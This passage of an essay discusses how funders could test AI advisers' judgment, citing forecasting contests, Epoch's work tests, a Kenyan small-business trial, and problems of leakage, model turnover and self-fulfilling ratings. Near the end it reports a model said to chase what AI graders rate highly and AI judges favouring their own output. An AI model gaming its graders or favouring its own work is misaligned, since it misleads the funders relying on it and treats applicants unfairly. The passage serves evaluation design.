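The agent wins easily, although each of its ideas is a fifth as likely to work. Trying many ideas is a good way to do research when tests take little time or money and the measure is reliable. But a foundation choosing a ten-year strategy gets only one attempt, so it needs an adviser whose first idea is good.

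Forecasting contests are closer to this situation, because a forecaster can't try out several futures and keep the best. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. These systems now have track records on short-term questions, but it is untested whether their skill, or that of human forecasters, carries over to questions that never resolve.

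Models have done worse on open-ended work than their forecasting would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) and graphic design. In October the two leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average, but that score covers more than planning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested the next month met Epoch's standard for its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Those are serious faults in an adviser on research strategy, though Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so the results partly reflect their taste.

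### Trials that judge advice by its effects

A randomised trial can test advice without anyone judging whether the advice is good. Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some of them access through WhatsApp to a business adviser built on GPT-4, and gave the others an ordinary business guide. The researchers then compared the two groups' revenues and profits over several months.

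On average, access to the AI adviser made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by roughly 15% to 20%, while those who had been doing badly ended up nearly 10% worse off. Otis and colleagues found that the struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the model's advice, the questions owners asked and what they did with the answers, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to hand out such a tool.

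GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two groups is still a useful warning, because a panel of experts who read the advice might have rated it highly for everyone and could not have known that some of the owners were losing money.

A foundation could run a similar trial on its own decisions. Whenever the AI adviser and a programme officer disagreed about which of two proposals to fund, the foundation could toss a coin to decide whose choice to follow. The difficulty, as in comparing two funders, is that detecting a gap between success rates of 5% and 10% would take about 430 disagreements decided in the adviser's favour and another 430 in the officer's. A trial that used outcomes known within months, such as whether a grantee hires the staff it planned to, would be far quicker but would test only how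 well the adviser judges whether grantees can carry out their plans.

### The case for an AI track record

AI advisers can judge far more cases than people can. A model could assess as many old proposals in a day as a foundation funds in ten years. A second model could assess the same proposals, so neither would benefit from easier cases. Researchers could also set the scoring rule and store every answer before looking up the results.

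An evaluator can also change one detail of a case, such as the applicant's university, and see whether the model's recommendation changes in a new session. If it does, the university affected it, whatever reasons the model gave. This is a better check than reading the reasons alone. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, some of the models' justifications relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

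For cheap projects, a funder can also carry out the option the model rejected and see how it turns out. Suppose a model chooses between two machine-learning experiments that cost $200 each. Running both experiments in 200 such pairs would cost $80,000 and would show how often the model picks the better one, to within about 7 percentage points. Few human advisers have had their judgment tested so thoroughly. However, the test would cover only small experiments, and a funder would still have to assume that the model's judgment also holds for a large research programme.

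### Why the record may mislead

Old cases are the most useful for testing judgment of long-run value because their results are known, but a model may have read about those results in training. A grant from 2026 avoids this problem but won't have ten years of results until 2036.

Evaluators can check for leakage before using a case. A comment on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much as it can. Giving the same prompt to an older model, trained before the paper existed, shows how much can be guessed without having seen the paper. This should detect whether a model has memorized the paper, but it is less likely to detect whether a model has learned only that a whole line of research succeeded. A developer could avoid the problem by training a model only on text written before the case, but the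 results would measure that model's judgment, not that of the more capable model a funder wants to use now.

Developers also replace models long before slow results arrive. Baig and colleagues published their results for Fable 5 in August 2026, and by November Epoch was testing Fable 5.2. A funder who consults a model about a ten-year strategy will almost certainly be using a different one when the strategy ends. The funder could keep a private set of old cases and accept a new model only if it does at least as well on them. That is sensible, and newer models' poor results on TASTE suggest that a funder shouldn't assume each release has better judgment. But the new model might still give worse advice on questions the old cases don't cover.

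A model's ratings can also look accurate because people act on them. Suppose the ratings are worthless, and that 20% of projects succeed with a grant and 5% succeed without one. If a foundation funds every project the model rates highly and no others, the highly rated projects will succeed four times as often as the rest. To test the ratings, the foundation would have to fund some low-rated projects at random, as it would to test human reviewers. Even this wouldn't be enough if other funders and job-seekers followed the same model, because the highly rated projects would then attract extra money and better staff.

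When no result ever arrives, people have to judge whether the advice was good, and a well-written memo can win them over. A model trained to please its judges may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, but a funder can test for the problem by having the model argue for its preferred option to one group of readers and for the rejected option to another. If the first memo convinces 70% of its readers and the second convinces 65%, nearly all of the model's success comes from its writing rather than its choice of option.

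Hong found that AI models used as judges preferred their own output to better work by people. A funder that screens applications with a model could therefore favour applicants who used the same model to write them. TASTE can't measure this bias, because Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in it. A funder could measure it by comparing the model's ratings of the same proposals in the applicants' own words and after the model had rewritten them without changing the plan.
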